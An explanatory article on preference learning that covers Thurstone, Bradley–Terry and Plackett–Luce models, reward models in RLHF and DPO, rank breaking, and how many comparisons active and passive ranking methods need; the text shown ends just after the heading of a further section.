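# Fitting a Preference Model or Eliciting Full Rankings: How AI Systems Learn What People Want

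## What is the difference between a ranking and a preference model?

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Developers of AI systems depend on it because much of what they want from a system can't be checked against a correct answer. People who can't write down what makes one summary better than another can usually still pick the better one. Psychologists were already using these methods in the 1920s to grade handwriting, and statisticians later used them to rate sports teams. The things people compare, called items, can be anything from election candidates to a chatbot's replies to the same prompt.

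A full ranking orders a set of items from a person's most preferred to least preferred. A latent utility is an unobserved number for each item, and the analyst assumes that these numbers govern the person's choices. Sorting the items by utility gives the ranking, but the utilities can't be recovered from the ranking because it doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one item to another. If a person ranks three replies A, B, C, the order is the same whether A is superb and the others are poor or all three are nearly tied.

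A ranking of three replies also gives no position to a fourth reply that the person never saw, and a list of three utilities gives it no score. To score a new reply, the analyst needs a further assumption, a rule that computes utility from a reply's features. A ranking has the advantage of needing few assumptions, while utilities need an account of how hidden numbers produce visible choices.

### From utilities to choices

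People don't always pick the item with the higher utility. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different days gives different answers. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and spaced it so that the impressions would follow a normal distribution.

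The modern name for this idea is the random utility model. Item $i$ has a latent utility $u_i$, the person adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$, and the result is

$$X_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The person names the item with the largest $X_i$ when asked for the best one, and sorts the items by $X_i$ when asked for a ranking. The probability of the order $\pi$ is therefore $P(X_{\pi(1)} > X_{\pi(2)} > \dots > X_{\pi(m)})$. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) mentions two causes of inconsistency besides noise: items too close to tell apart, and several utilities that conflict within one person.

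The shape of the noise is what separates the named models. Thurstone's has normal noise. In his simplest case the noise has the same standard deviation $s$ for every item and is uncorrelated between items, which gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model has Gumbel noise instead, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution $\exp(-e^{-g})$, and its formula is

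$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a gap of zero gives even odds and a gap of three gives a 95% probability. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) traces the model past Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

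*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains why Gumbel noise gives such a simple formula by turning each noisy utility $X_i$ into a waiting time, $e^{-X_i}$. These times behave like the decay times of radioactive atoms, with item $i$ decaying at rate $e^{u_i}$. The item with the largest noisy utility has the shortest wait, and the chance that a given atom decays first is its share of the total rate.

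The same picture leads to rankings. Once the first atom has decayed, the race among the others starts afresh, so second place goes to the winner among those that remain, and so on down the list. This is the Plackett–Luce model:

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{u_{\pi(k)}}}{\sum_{l=k}^{m} e^{u_{\pi(l)}}}.$$

With two items, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Hunter also proves that the model is internally consistent, which means the chance that A ranks above B doesn't depend on which other items are on the list.

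Suppose three items have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and beats the third with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. To produce the correct order, a person must pick the first item from all three, which has probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 66.5%, and then pick the second over the third, which has probability 73%. The probability of both is about 49%. The other five orders range from 22% for a swap of the top two to 2% for the exact reverse. So even a person whose utilities are stable and clearly spaced gives a ranking that doesn't match them about half the time. A single ranking is a noisy observation of someone's preferences, much as a single pairwise comparison is.

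People use Gumbel noise more because it is convenient than because evidence favors it. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, fitted models with Gumbel and normal noise to votes in a public election and to people's rankings of sushi. Except when data were scarce, normal noise fitted better, and it also better predicted rankings held back from the fit. But fitting the normal version requires a slow simulation, while Gumbel noise gives the Plackett–Luce model, whose probabilities have a one-line formula.

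### Fitting the numbers

Analysts usually estimate utilities by maximum likelihood: they look for the values that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Suppose A beat B in seven comparisons out of ten. Under Bradley–Terry the probability of that record, as a function of the utility gap $d$, is proportional to $\sigma(d)^7(1-\sigma(d))^3$. It peaks where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so the estimate is $d = \ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. With many items the analyst maximizes the sum

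$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ counts the times $i$ beat $j$.

No closed formula gives the answer, but Zermelo found an iteration that does. Write $\gamma_i = e^{u_i}$ for the strength of item $i$, start from any positive values, and keep replacing each strength by

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)},$$

where $W_i$ is the item's number of wins and $N_{ij}$ the number of times $i$ met $j$. Each round raises the likelihood. As Hunter explains, the iteration settles on a single best answer provided that nobody can split the items into two groups of which one never loses to the other. If such a split exists, pushing the winning group's utilities higher always improves the fit, and the estimates run off to infinity. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary too, so the analyst fixes one utility at zero.

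### Where the preference model enters a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this machinery to chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps that became standard. First, hired labelers wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Second, labelers judged several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a network $r_\theta(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns one score. The score stands in for the latent utility, and Bradley–Terry turns a difference of scores into a probability. The network's parameters $\theta$ are again fitted by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$,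 where $y_w$ is the reply the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Third, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model of step one. This last step uses the labelers' judgments only indirectly, through the fitted scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the derivation. The goal of step three has an exact solution: the best language model $\pi^*$ gives each reply the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from step one, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible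 replies that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward, measured in units of $\beta$:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is too computationally demanding to calculate, but it is the same for any two replies to one prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The resulting loss contains only the language model's own probabilities, which now serve as utilities. This loss still relies on a preference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO removes the separate reward network but keeps the assumption that one number per reply accounts for people's pairwise choices.

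### Three choices, not one

"Ranking or preference model?" sounds like a single decision. Developers in fact make three, and can make each without settling the others.

The query format is what a method asks of a person. Pairs are the most familiar format, but *Lecture 8*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF, shows several others in use: pairs with a "tie" button, an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a thumbs-up on a single reply, and picking the best of several images. Lambert reports that, whatever the format, almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected reply and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss.

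Rankings and preference models also differ in their target, which is an order for a ranking and a set of parameters, such as utilities, for a preference model. Both can be estimated statistically. In the eighteenth century Condorcet treated voting as a problem of estimation. He supposed that a true ranking exists and that a voter's judgment of any pair agrees with it with the same probability $p > 1/2$. Kemeny's voting rule uses maximum likelihood to find the ranking that makes the votes most likely under this assumption, but it returns only an order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that it ignores strength of preference, since $p$ is the same for a near-tie and a landslide. Kemeny's ranking is also hard to compute. The same is true of the closely related Mallows model, which generates whole rankings around a central one. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013)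 notes that finding the model's most likely central ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

Full rankings can also be used to fit a model's parameters. Hunter's example is the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which had 36 races, each with a complete finishing order of 43 drivers. He dropped four drivers who had come last in every race they entered, because their estimates would have diverged to minus infinity, and fitted a Plackett–Luce strength to each of the other 83. Mark Martin's strength was 2.08 and Tony Stewart's was 1.83, on a scale where one of the weakest drivers is at zero. A list of drivers in order of strength would show only that Martin ranks above Stewart, while the fitted gap of 0.25 implies that Martin finishes ahead in about 56% of the races they both enter.

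The last choice is whether to estimate a separate number for each item or to compute all the numbers with one shared function. Hunter estimated a separate number for each driver, so a driver who joined the series in 2003 would have had no estimate. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, in its entry *Bradley Terry model*, describes an early version of the shared function by A. Springall, in which an item's log-strength is a weighted sum of its measured features and the analyst estimates only the weights. Reward models extend this idea. In the simplest form that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns the prompt and reply into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, with 4,096 entries for a model such as LLaMA 7B. The reward is $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is a single vector of weights. Fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two replies' features.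 In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with the weights. Either way, the model can score a reply that no person has judged, but the quality of that score depends on how well the function generalizes.

| Example | Form of the data | Target | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's voting rule | Voters' rankings | An order | No utilities |
| Thurstone's handwriting scale | Pairs | Parameters | One per specimen |
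| Hunter's car races | Full finishing orders | Parameters | One per driver |
| Ouyang and colleagues' reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 replies | Parameters | One network for all replies |

### Breaking a ranking into pairs

The last row of the table omits a step. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings to speed up data collection, but their loss takes pairs. Rank breaking converts a ranking into pairs by listing every pairwise comparison it implies. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of a four-item ranking, $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$, which yields six pairs: $b$ over $a$, $c$ and $d$; $a$ over $c$ and $d$; and $c$ over $d$. In general, a ranking of $K$ items yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the rankings from InstructGPT's labelers yielded between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

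These pairs are not independent evidence, as the three items from before show. If a person with utilities 2, 1 and 0 answers three separate pairwise questions, with fresh noise each time, all three answers are right 47% of the time, and about 13% of the time they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A person who ranks the three items draws the noise once per item, so the order is right 49% of the time and a cycle cannot occur. An analyst who splits the ranking into pairs and treats them as independent therefore uses the wrong probabilities, though the error is small in this case.

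When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each reply appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also took less computation because the network processed each reply only once. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the loss needs to be averaged within each prompt, because otherwise a prompt with nine replies would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

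The false assumption of independence apparently does little harm to the estimates when rankings are complete. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) proves error bounds for simple rank breaking that are comparable to those for a method that uses the full ranking probability. The risk is greater with incomplete rankings, which leave the order of some items open. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) considers this case. If the analyst extracts every pair such a ranking implies and weights them all equally, the estimates can stay wrong however much data comes in. To get consistent estimates, the analyst has to select pairs more carefully, starting from items that divide the others cleanly into better and worse.

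### Why nobody can rank every reply

A voter can reasonably rank a handful of election candidates, but a language model has too many possible replies to rank. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to read, let alone put in order. Each prompt would also need its own ranking.

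Liu and colleagues note that classical ranking models compare a fixed collection of items with fixed scores, while RLHF compares replies that the language model generates as it goes, in a context that changes with every prompt. InstructGPT's reward model had about 33,000 training prompts with at most nine replies each, so its labelers ranked at most about 300,000 replies. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new replies that no one had ranked but that still needed scores. In this kind of training, full rankings can only serve as data about a few replies at a time, and a function fitted to that data has to score all the others.

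## How many comparisons does each approach need?

Every comparison takes someone's time. The number an analyst needs depends mostly on how reliably people answer and how many unknown numbers describe their preferences. The simplest case is a person who never makes a mistake.

### Sorting with perfect answers

Suppose a person has a fixed order of $n$ items in mind and answers every pairwise question in line with it. Before the first question, the right order could be any of $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Each answer has two possible values, so $q$ answers can produce at most $2^q$ different records. If two orders led to the same record, the analyst couldn't tell them apart. So $2^q$ must be at least $n!$, which means

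$$q \ge \log_2 n! \approx n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n.$$

Each answer supplies at most one bit of information, so guaranteeing a full ranking takes at least $\log_2 N$ questions, where $N$ is the number of possible orders. Three items have six possible orders, and $\log_2 6$ is about 2.58, so two questions can't always settle their order. A hundred items have about $9 \times 10^{157}$ possible orders and need at least 525 questions.

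Ordinary sorting comes close to this minimum. The analyst builds up a sorted list one item at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. The hundredth item takes at most seven questions, and all 100 items together take at most 573. Asking about every pair would take 4,950. Sorting takes fewer questions because it relies on consistent preferences. If A beats B and B beats C, the analyst doesn't need to ask about A and C. The number of questions needed to sort $n$ items is "of order $n \log n$", meaning that it grows in proportion to $n \log n$ when $n$ is large.

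Other ways of asking don't beat this rate. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) consider a recommender that proposes a complete ranking of restaurants, after which the user points out one pair in the wrong order. Their method always proposes an order from the "center of gravity" of those still possible, so each correction rules out at least 37% of them. Ranking 100 items takes at most about 790 rounds, and the number of rounds again grows as $n \log n$. Ratings do worse when each user has private thresholds for giving a high or low score. In that case, according to *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), the number of users needed to order $n$ items almost perfectly grows at least as fast as $n^2$.

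### When a few numbers determine the order

The $n \log n$ bound assumes that every order is possible. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) worked out how many fewer comparisons ranking needs when people's orders follow a simple pattern. They place each item at a known point in a space of $d$ dimensions. Each person also has a point in that space, called the ideal point, and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it.

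Three cups of coffee contain 0, 2 and 6 grams of sugar, and each person prefers cups closer to their ideal amount. Someone whose ideal is below 1 gram ranks them 0, 2, 6. The ranking changes at 1, 3 and 4 grams, which are the halfway points between pairs of cups. It is 2, 0, 6 for ideals between 1 and 3 grams, 2, 6, 0 between 3 and 4 grams, and 6, 2, 0 above 4 grams. Only four of the six orders can occur, because nobody ranks the middle cup last.

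With two dimensions, such as sugar and milk, the points equally far from two cups form a line. In $d$ dimensions they form a hyperplane, the general counterpart of a line. Each comparison shows which side of its hyperplane the ideal point is on. The hyperplanes for all the pairs divide the space into regions, and everyone whose ideal point lies in the same region has the same ranking, so there are as many possible rankings as regions.

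Call that number $Q(n,d)$ for $n$ items. One more item brings $n$ new hyperplanes, one between it and each earlier item. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into $Q(n,d-1)$ pieces, and every piece splits an old region in two. (New hyperplanes cross each other only on old ones, since a point equally far from the new item and two earlier items is also equally far from those two.) This gives the recursion

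$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1), \qquad Q(1,d) = Q(n,0) = 1.$$

In one dimension it adds up to $Q(n,1) = 1 + n(n-1)/2$, which is 4 for the three cups and 4,951 for 100 items. Putting that result back into the recursion gives the number for two dimensions:

$$Q(100,2) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{99} k\left(1 + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right) = 12{,}092{,}026.$$

Identifying one of twelve million rankings takes only 23.5 bits, compared with 525 bits for an arbitrary order. The number of rankings grows as $n^{2d}$, so the minimum number of questions grows as $2d\log_2 n$. Doubling the number of items adds only about $2d$ questions to that minimum.

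#### Asking only what is still open

The analyst can get near this minimum by skipping questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones. Jamieson and Nowak's procedure adds the items one by one in random order. The answers so far confine the ideal point to a single region. For each earlier item, the analyst checks whether the hyperplane between that item and the new one passes through the region. If it does, the question is ambiguous and the analyst asks it; otherwise the analyst can fill in the answer, because the whole region lies on one side.

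Ambiguous questions become rare as items are added. After $k$ items there are roughly $k^{2d}$ regions, and a new hyperplane crosses roughly $k^{2d-2}$ of them, so its chance of crossing the region that matches the person's ranking is of order $1/k^2$. The next item brings $k$ possible questions, so the expected number that need asking is about $k \cdot 1/k^2 = 1/k$. Summing this over all $n$ items gives an average total of a constant times $d \log n$. Jamieson and Nowak average over all possible rankings, treating each as equally likely. In their simulations with 100 items and 1 to 100 dimensions, the number of questions never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum.

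The 23.5 bits are enough to locate a person only if the analyst already knows where the items lie, and working that out takes additional effort. Some cases also need far more questions than the average. In two or more dimensions, items can be arranged so that one region has $n-1$ sides. If a person's ideal point is in that region, the analyst has to ask about every side, since each unchecked side leaves another ranking possible. With 100 items, that means at least 99 questions.

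Choosing questions at random loses nearly all the savings if the goal is the exact ranking. A region in the plane has at least two sides, and the analyst must have asked the question that corresponds to each. With $q$ random questions out of 4,950, the chance of having asked both is at most about $(q/4950)^2$, so even a 50% chance takes about 3,500 questions. An approximate ranking takes far fewer, because answers to random questions also shrink the region, and the only pairs left undecided are those whose hyperplanes still cross it.

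#### Allowing for mistakes

One wrong answer can permanently send this procedure to the wrong region. If a person's mistakes are independent each time, the procedure can guard against this by repeating every ambiguous question and taking the majority answer. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, 32 repeats per question are enough to rank 100 items correctly with 95% probability when 10% of the answers are wrong, and 128 are enough when 30% are wrong.

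Repeating a comparison doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak compare two items, A and B, indirectly through other items. If item C ranks between A and B, then "A beats C" and "C beats B" together count as a vote for A over B. The analyst collects such votes from a random set of items that might lie between the two. When A and B are so close in rank that there are too few candidates, the analyst leaves out the one being added. The procedure therefore guarantees an exact order for only part of the ranking and an approximate order for the rest. It needs on the order of $d \log^2 n$ comparisons on average.

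They tested this version on 100 sonar recordings, using people's judgments of how similar the recordings sounded to rank the others by similarity to a given one. With the recordings mapped in two dimensions, the procedure used 14.5% of all possible comparisons and put 31% of pairs in the wrong order. With three dimensions, it used 18.5% and got 29% wrong. Most of this error came from the map, since rankings read directly off it disagreed with people on 23% of pairs in two dimensions and 21% in three.

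So the procedure lost relatively little accuracy beyond what the map had already lost. But 14.5% of the comparisons is about 700 questions per ranking, more than an optimal sorting method would need if every answer were correct, because the procedure settled each ambiguous question by a vote of up to 30 comparisons. The researchers had also drawn the map from the same similarity judgments, and the 14.5% doesn't include the judgments needed to draw it. They didn't try the same number of random questions, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the careful selection helped.

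### When close items are hard to tell apart

Jamieson and Nowak's calculation with repeated questions puts the same ceiling on the error rate for every pair. In a random utility model, the error rate depends on the pair, and it approaches one half as two items get closer. Suppose A beats B with probability $p > 1/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, guarantees that the majority of $q$ comparisons favors A with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

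$$q \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

If A wins 60% of the time, 150 comparisons are enough for 95% confidence. If A wins 51% of the time, it takes about 15,000, a hundred times as many, because the margin over 50% is one tenth as large.

Suppose the 100 items in the example follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities spaced 0.04 apart from 0 to about 4. The best item beats the worst 98% of the time, but each item beats the one just below it only 51% of the time. Checking all 99 neighboring pairs to the same standard would take about 1.5 million comparisons, compared with 525 to rank the items with perfect answers.

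#### Ranking by counting wins

In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) showed how to rank items from pairwise comparisons without assuming any utilities. They order items by Borda count, the chance that an item beats another item drawn at random. If the data come from a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, this order matches the order by utility.

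Their method proceeds in rounds. In each round the analyst compares every item that still lacks a place with a random opponent and updates its share of wins. After $t$ rounds the analyst computes a margin of error, $4\alpha_t$, from

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(125\,n \ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\big)}{t}}.$$

To find the best $k$ items, the analyst accepts an item once its share of wins exceeds that of the item in place $k+1$ by more than the margin, and rejects it once its share falls below that of the item in place $k$ by more than the margin. After that, the item is compared only as an opponent for items that are still undecided. A full ranking works the same way, except that each item's share must differ from those of its neighbors on both sides by more than the margin. The constants in the margin are cautious, and Heckel and colleagues found in simulations that a much narrower margin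 was still reliable.

The cost depends on the squares of the gaps between Borda counts. Write $\tau_1 > \tau_2 > \dots > \tau_n$ for the counts in order. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the cost of finding the best $k$ items by this method is

$$\sum_{i \le k} \frac{1}{(\tau_i - \tau_{k+1})^2} + \sum_{i > k} \frac{1}{(\tau_k - \tau_i)^2}, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{n}{(\tau_k - \tau_{k+1})^2}$$

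when the analyst fixes random pairs in advance. Random pairs make every item as expensive as the two at the boundary. Active selection, which means choosing the next question in the light of the answers so far, pays that price only for items near the boundary. If 100 items have Borda counts 0.01 apart and the analyst wants the top half, the two formulas give about 33,000 and one million. As $n$ grows with even spacing, the costs grow as $n^2$ and $n^3$.

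A full ranking benefits less from active selection. When items are evenly spaced, each has a close neighbor, so the active method has no easy items to save comparisons on, and the number it needs also grows as $n^3$. Active selection helps with a full ranking only when some gaps are much wider than others. Heckel and colleagues looked at two online surveys, one about environmental proposals for New York City and the other about education policy. They concluded from the spread of the scores that active selection would have saved many questions, but they did not rerun the surveys to check.

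#### What Bradley–Terry saves

Heckel and colleagues proved that knowing the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, as long as every outcome stays reasonably uncertain. They first show that any method that is reliable on Bradley–Terry data must make a number of comparisons proportional to the same sum of inverse squared gaps, even if the analyst knows the formula in advance. Counting wins, which uses no preference model, already achieves this up to logarithmic factors. They then show that for any possible set of Borda counts, some Bradley–Terry model has exactly the same counts, so assuming the model doesn't exclude the difficult cases. Both results also hold for Thurstone's model.

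To see why, suppose one item's utility rises just enough to lift it above its neighbor, while all the other utilities stay the same. This changes only the probabilities for comparisons involving that item, and it changes them by about the size of the gap between the two items. To detect the change, the analyst needs a number of these comparisons inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The analyst would need that many even with perfect knowledge of the other 99 utilities, because each item's utility can take any value.

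The result fails when outcomes are nearly certain, because a single comparison then almost settles which of two items ranks higher, and the analyst can sort the items. Heckel and colleagues give the example of finding the best of $n$ items whose utilities are very far apart. Methods based on sorting need at most on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, while counting wins against random opponents needs on the order of $n^2 \log n$. In their simulations with ten items, counting wins beat two rival methods at moderate win probabilities but lost to them when some items almost always won.

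Heckel and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is slightly wrong, by starting with Bradley–Terry probabilities for ten items and replacing a growing share of them with random numbers. Counting wins still found the best item with the promised reliability. The two competing algorithms, one built for Plackett–Luce choices and the other for a looser kind of consistency between pairs, needed many more comparisons and often chose the wrong item. The test favors counting wins, because "best" meant the highest Borda count, which counting wins estimates. Heckel and colleagues also acknowledge that the competing algorithms weren't designed for such data. Still, an analyst who only wants an order loses little by not assuming Bradley–Terry, and avoids the risk that the formula is wrong.

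The logarithmic factor that Heckel and colleagues left open has since shrunk for some problems. In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) assume one utility per item and look for the best $k$. As the allowed chance of error approaches zero, the number of comparisons their method needs matches the theoretical minimum, including constants. They treat the choice of questions as a game in which one player divides the comparisons among pairs and an adversary picks the pair that those comparisons distinguish least well. Any wrong answer must reverse at least one pair made up of one top-$k$ item and one item outside the top $k$, and for the top 5 of 100 there are only 475 such pairs. The main benefit of the utility model here is that it makes the calculation fast, since Goldberger and Rudi note that without utilities, finding the most confusing alternative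 becomes a combinatorial search.

### Free utilities and shared weights

Jamieson and Nowak's model reduced the minimum from 525 questions to 24, while Bradley–Terry barely reduces it. The difference comes from how many orders each model allows. Bradley–Terry restricts the probabilities of choices, but any order of 100 items agrees with some set of 100 utilities, so all $100!$ orders remain possible. In Jamieson and Nowak's model, the order depends on an ideal point in the plane, which has only two coordinates. Moving that point reorders many items at once, so far fewer orders are possible.

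| Assumption about 100 items | Numbers to estimate | Possible orders | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order can occur | None | $9.3 \times 10^{157}$ | 525 |
| One free utility per item | 99 | $9.3 \times 10^{157}$ | 525 |
| Ideal point in three dimensions | 3 | 19.4 billion | 34.2 |
| Ideal point in two dimensions | 2 | 12.1 million | 23.5 |
| Ideal point on a line | 1 | 4,951 | 12.3 |

Mistakes also add fewer rounds when a few numbers determine the order. Suppose the user who corrects a proposed ranking makes up to $f$ false corrections. Alon and colleagues prove that learning an arbitrary order takes on the order of $n \log n + nf$ rounds, so the number of rounds each false correction adds grows with the number of items. If a weighted sum of each item's $d$ features determines the order, at most on the order of $d^2 \log n + df$ rounds are enough, and the number added by each false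 correction depends only on $d$.

#### The rate for a linear reward

The linear reward model has the same kind of structure, with a single set of $d$ weights $\eta$ for all replies. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze how quickly the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\eta$ improves. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the features of the two replies in comparison $t$, and let $N$ be the number of comparisons. If people choose according to Bradley–Terry, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

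$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big((\hat\eta-\eta)^\top \Delta_t\big)^2} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward gap across the pairs that people compared. The number of possible replies doesn't appear on the right side, so a reward model can work even when nobody can rank every reply. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping the same error with twice as many weights takes twice as many. The factor $C$ grows steeply with the range of the rewards, because people's answers become predictable when gaps are large.

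Giving each item its own free utility is a special case of this formula, in which each item's only feature is its identity. The number of weights is then one less than the number of items, because the zero point is arbitrary. For 100 items, free utilities require about 50 times as many comparisons as two shared weights to reach the same typical error. Near ties still require many comparisons in both cases, since an exact order requires errors smaller than the narrowest gap. With shared weights, however, the number of comparisons needed for that precision is proportional to the number of weights instead of the number of items.

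#### Which comparisons to collect

Shared weights also let the analyst connect items that no chain of comparisons links. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four items and two yes-or-no features. Suppose the items are replies and the features are "cites a source" and "uses bullet points". People compare a reply that has both features with one that has neither, and a reply that only cites a source with one that only uses bullets. If "both" beats "neither" 88% of the time, the two weights add up to 2. If "source only" beats "bullets only" 73% of the time, the weights differ by 1. The weights are then 1.5 for citing a source and 0.5 for using bullets, so "both" should beat "source only" 62% of the time, although nobody compared them. If each reply had its own free utility instead, the two pairs would have no common scale. The inference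 assumes that the features add up, so it would mislead if bullets helped only in replies without a source.

Li and Xu's main results concern the number of answers required for a fixed list of questions. Earlier bounds often depended on the single combination of features that the questions measured worst. Li and Xu's bound depends on the combined uncertainty over all the combinations, which can be much smaller, and they prove that no method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their results also show how much the division of comparisons between the questions matters. In the four-item example, splitting $N$ comparisons evenly between the two questions gives a minimum squared error proportional to $2/N$. If the analyst asks one question only once and uses all the other comparisons on the second, the corresponding figure never falls below 1/2. Thousands of answers about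 "both" against "neither" determine the sum of the weights precisely but give no information about how that sum is divided between them.

A good question therefore pairs replies that differ in ways the data haven't yet covered, and its answer should be hard to predict. Liu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, express this with Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer narrows down the weights. For a comparison with feature difference $\Delta$ and win probability $p$, it is

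$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. With the same difference in features, a question whose answer is 99% predictable therefore gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an even one. Classical experimental design uses this measure to choose the batch of comparisons with the greatest total information. Because the probabilities depend on the unknown weights, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from earlier answers and update the choice of comparisons as new answers arrive.

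*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) extends such methods beyond the linear case. It studies how to choose the best option for each context, such as which language model should answer a given prompt. The method directs comparisons to pairs that are uncertain and informative, and it works with neural-network reward models as long as their estimates improve fast enough. The number of comparisons it needs grows at the best possible rate, and in experiments it identified the best models with significantly fewer comparisons than uniform sampling did.

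Analysts can share parameters across tasks as well as across items. Scoring 100 language models separately on each of 100 tasks means estimating 10,000 numbers. If two hidden traits per model and two per task are enough to reproduce those scores, analysts need to estimate only 400. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses this kind of structure to rank models on each task, which reduces the comparisons needed per task from order $d^2$ to order $d$, where $d$ measures the size of the problem.

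#### How few is "few" for a language model?

A real reward model has far fewer weights than there are possible replies, but it can still have thousands. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 12,288 weights and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 0.35, before multiplying by a constant that may be large. The situation is probably better in practice than this suggests, because the features of sensible replies tend to vary along far fewer directions, as Zhu and colleagues point out. But their theorem takes the features as fixed, while developers usually train the whole network, which leaves more to learn from the same comparisons.

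A small average error also doesn't ensure that the reward model picks good replies. The error bound covers the kinds of pairs that people compared, and the reply with the highest estimated reward may be of a kind they rarely saw. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with only four possible replies where choosing the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the analyst collects from the same source. They propose scoring each reply at the low end of its plausible range, so that a reply with little evidence behind it isn't chosen just because its estimate happens to be too high. In their example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. They see the penalty in InstructGPT's training, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, as a rough version of the same precaution.

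## What does a ranked list add to a pair, and what does it cost?

The counts so far were mostly for pairwise questions. A developer can also show someone several replies at once and ask for the best one, the best and the worst, or a full ranking. A longer answer gives the analyst more information but requires the person to read and compare more replies.

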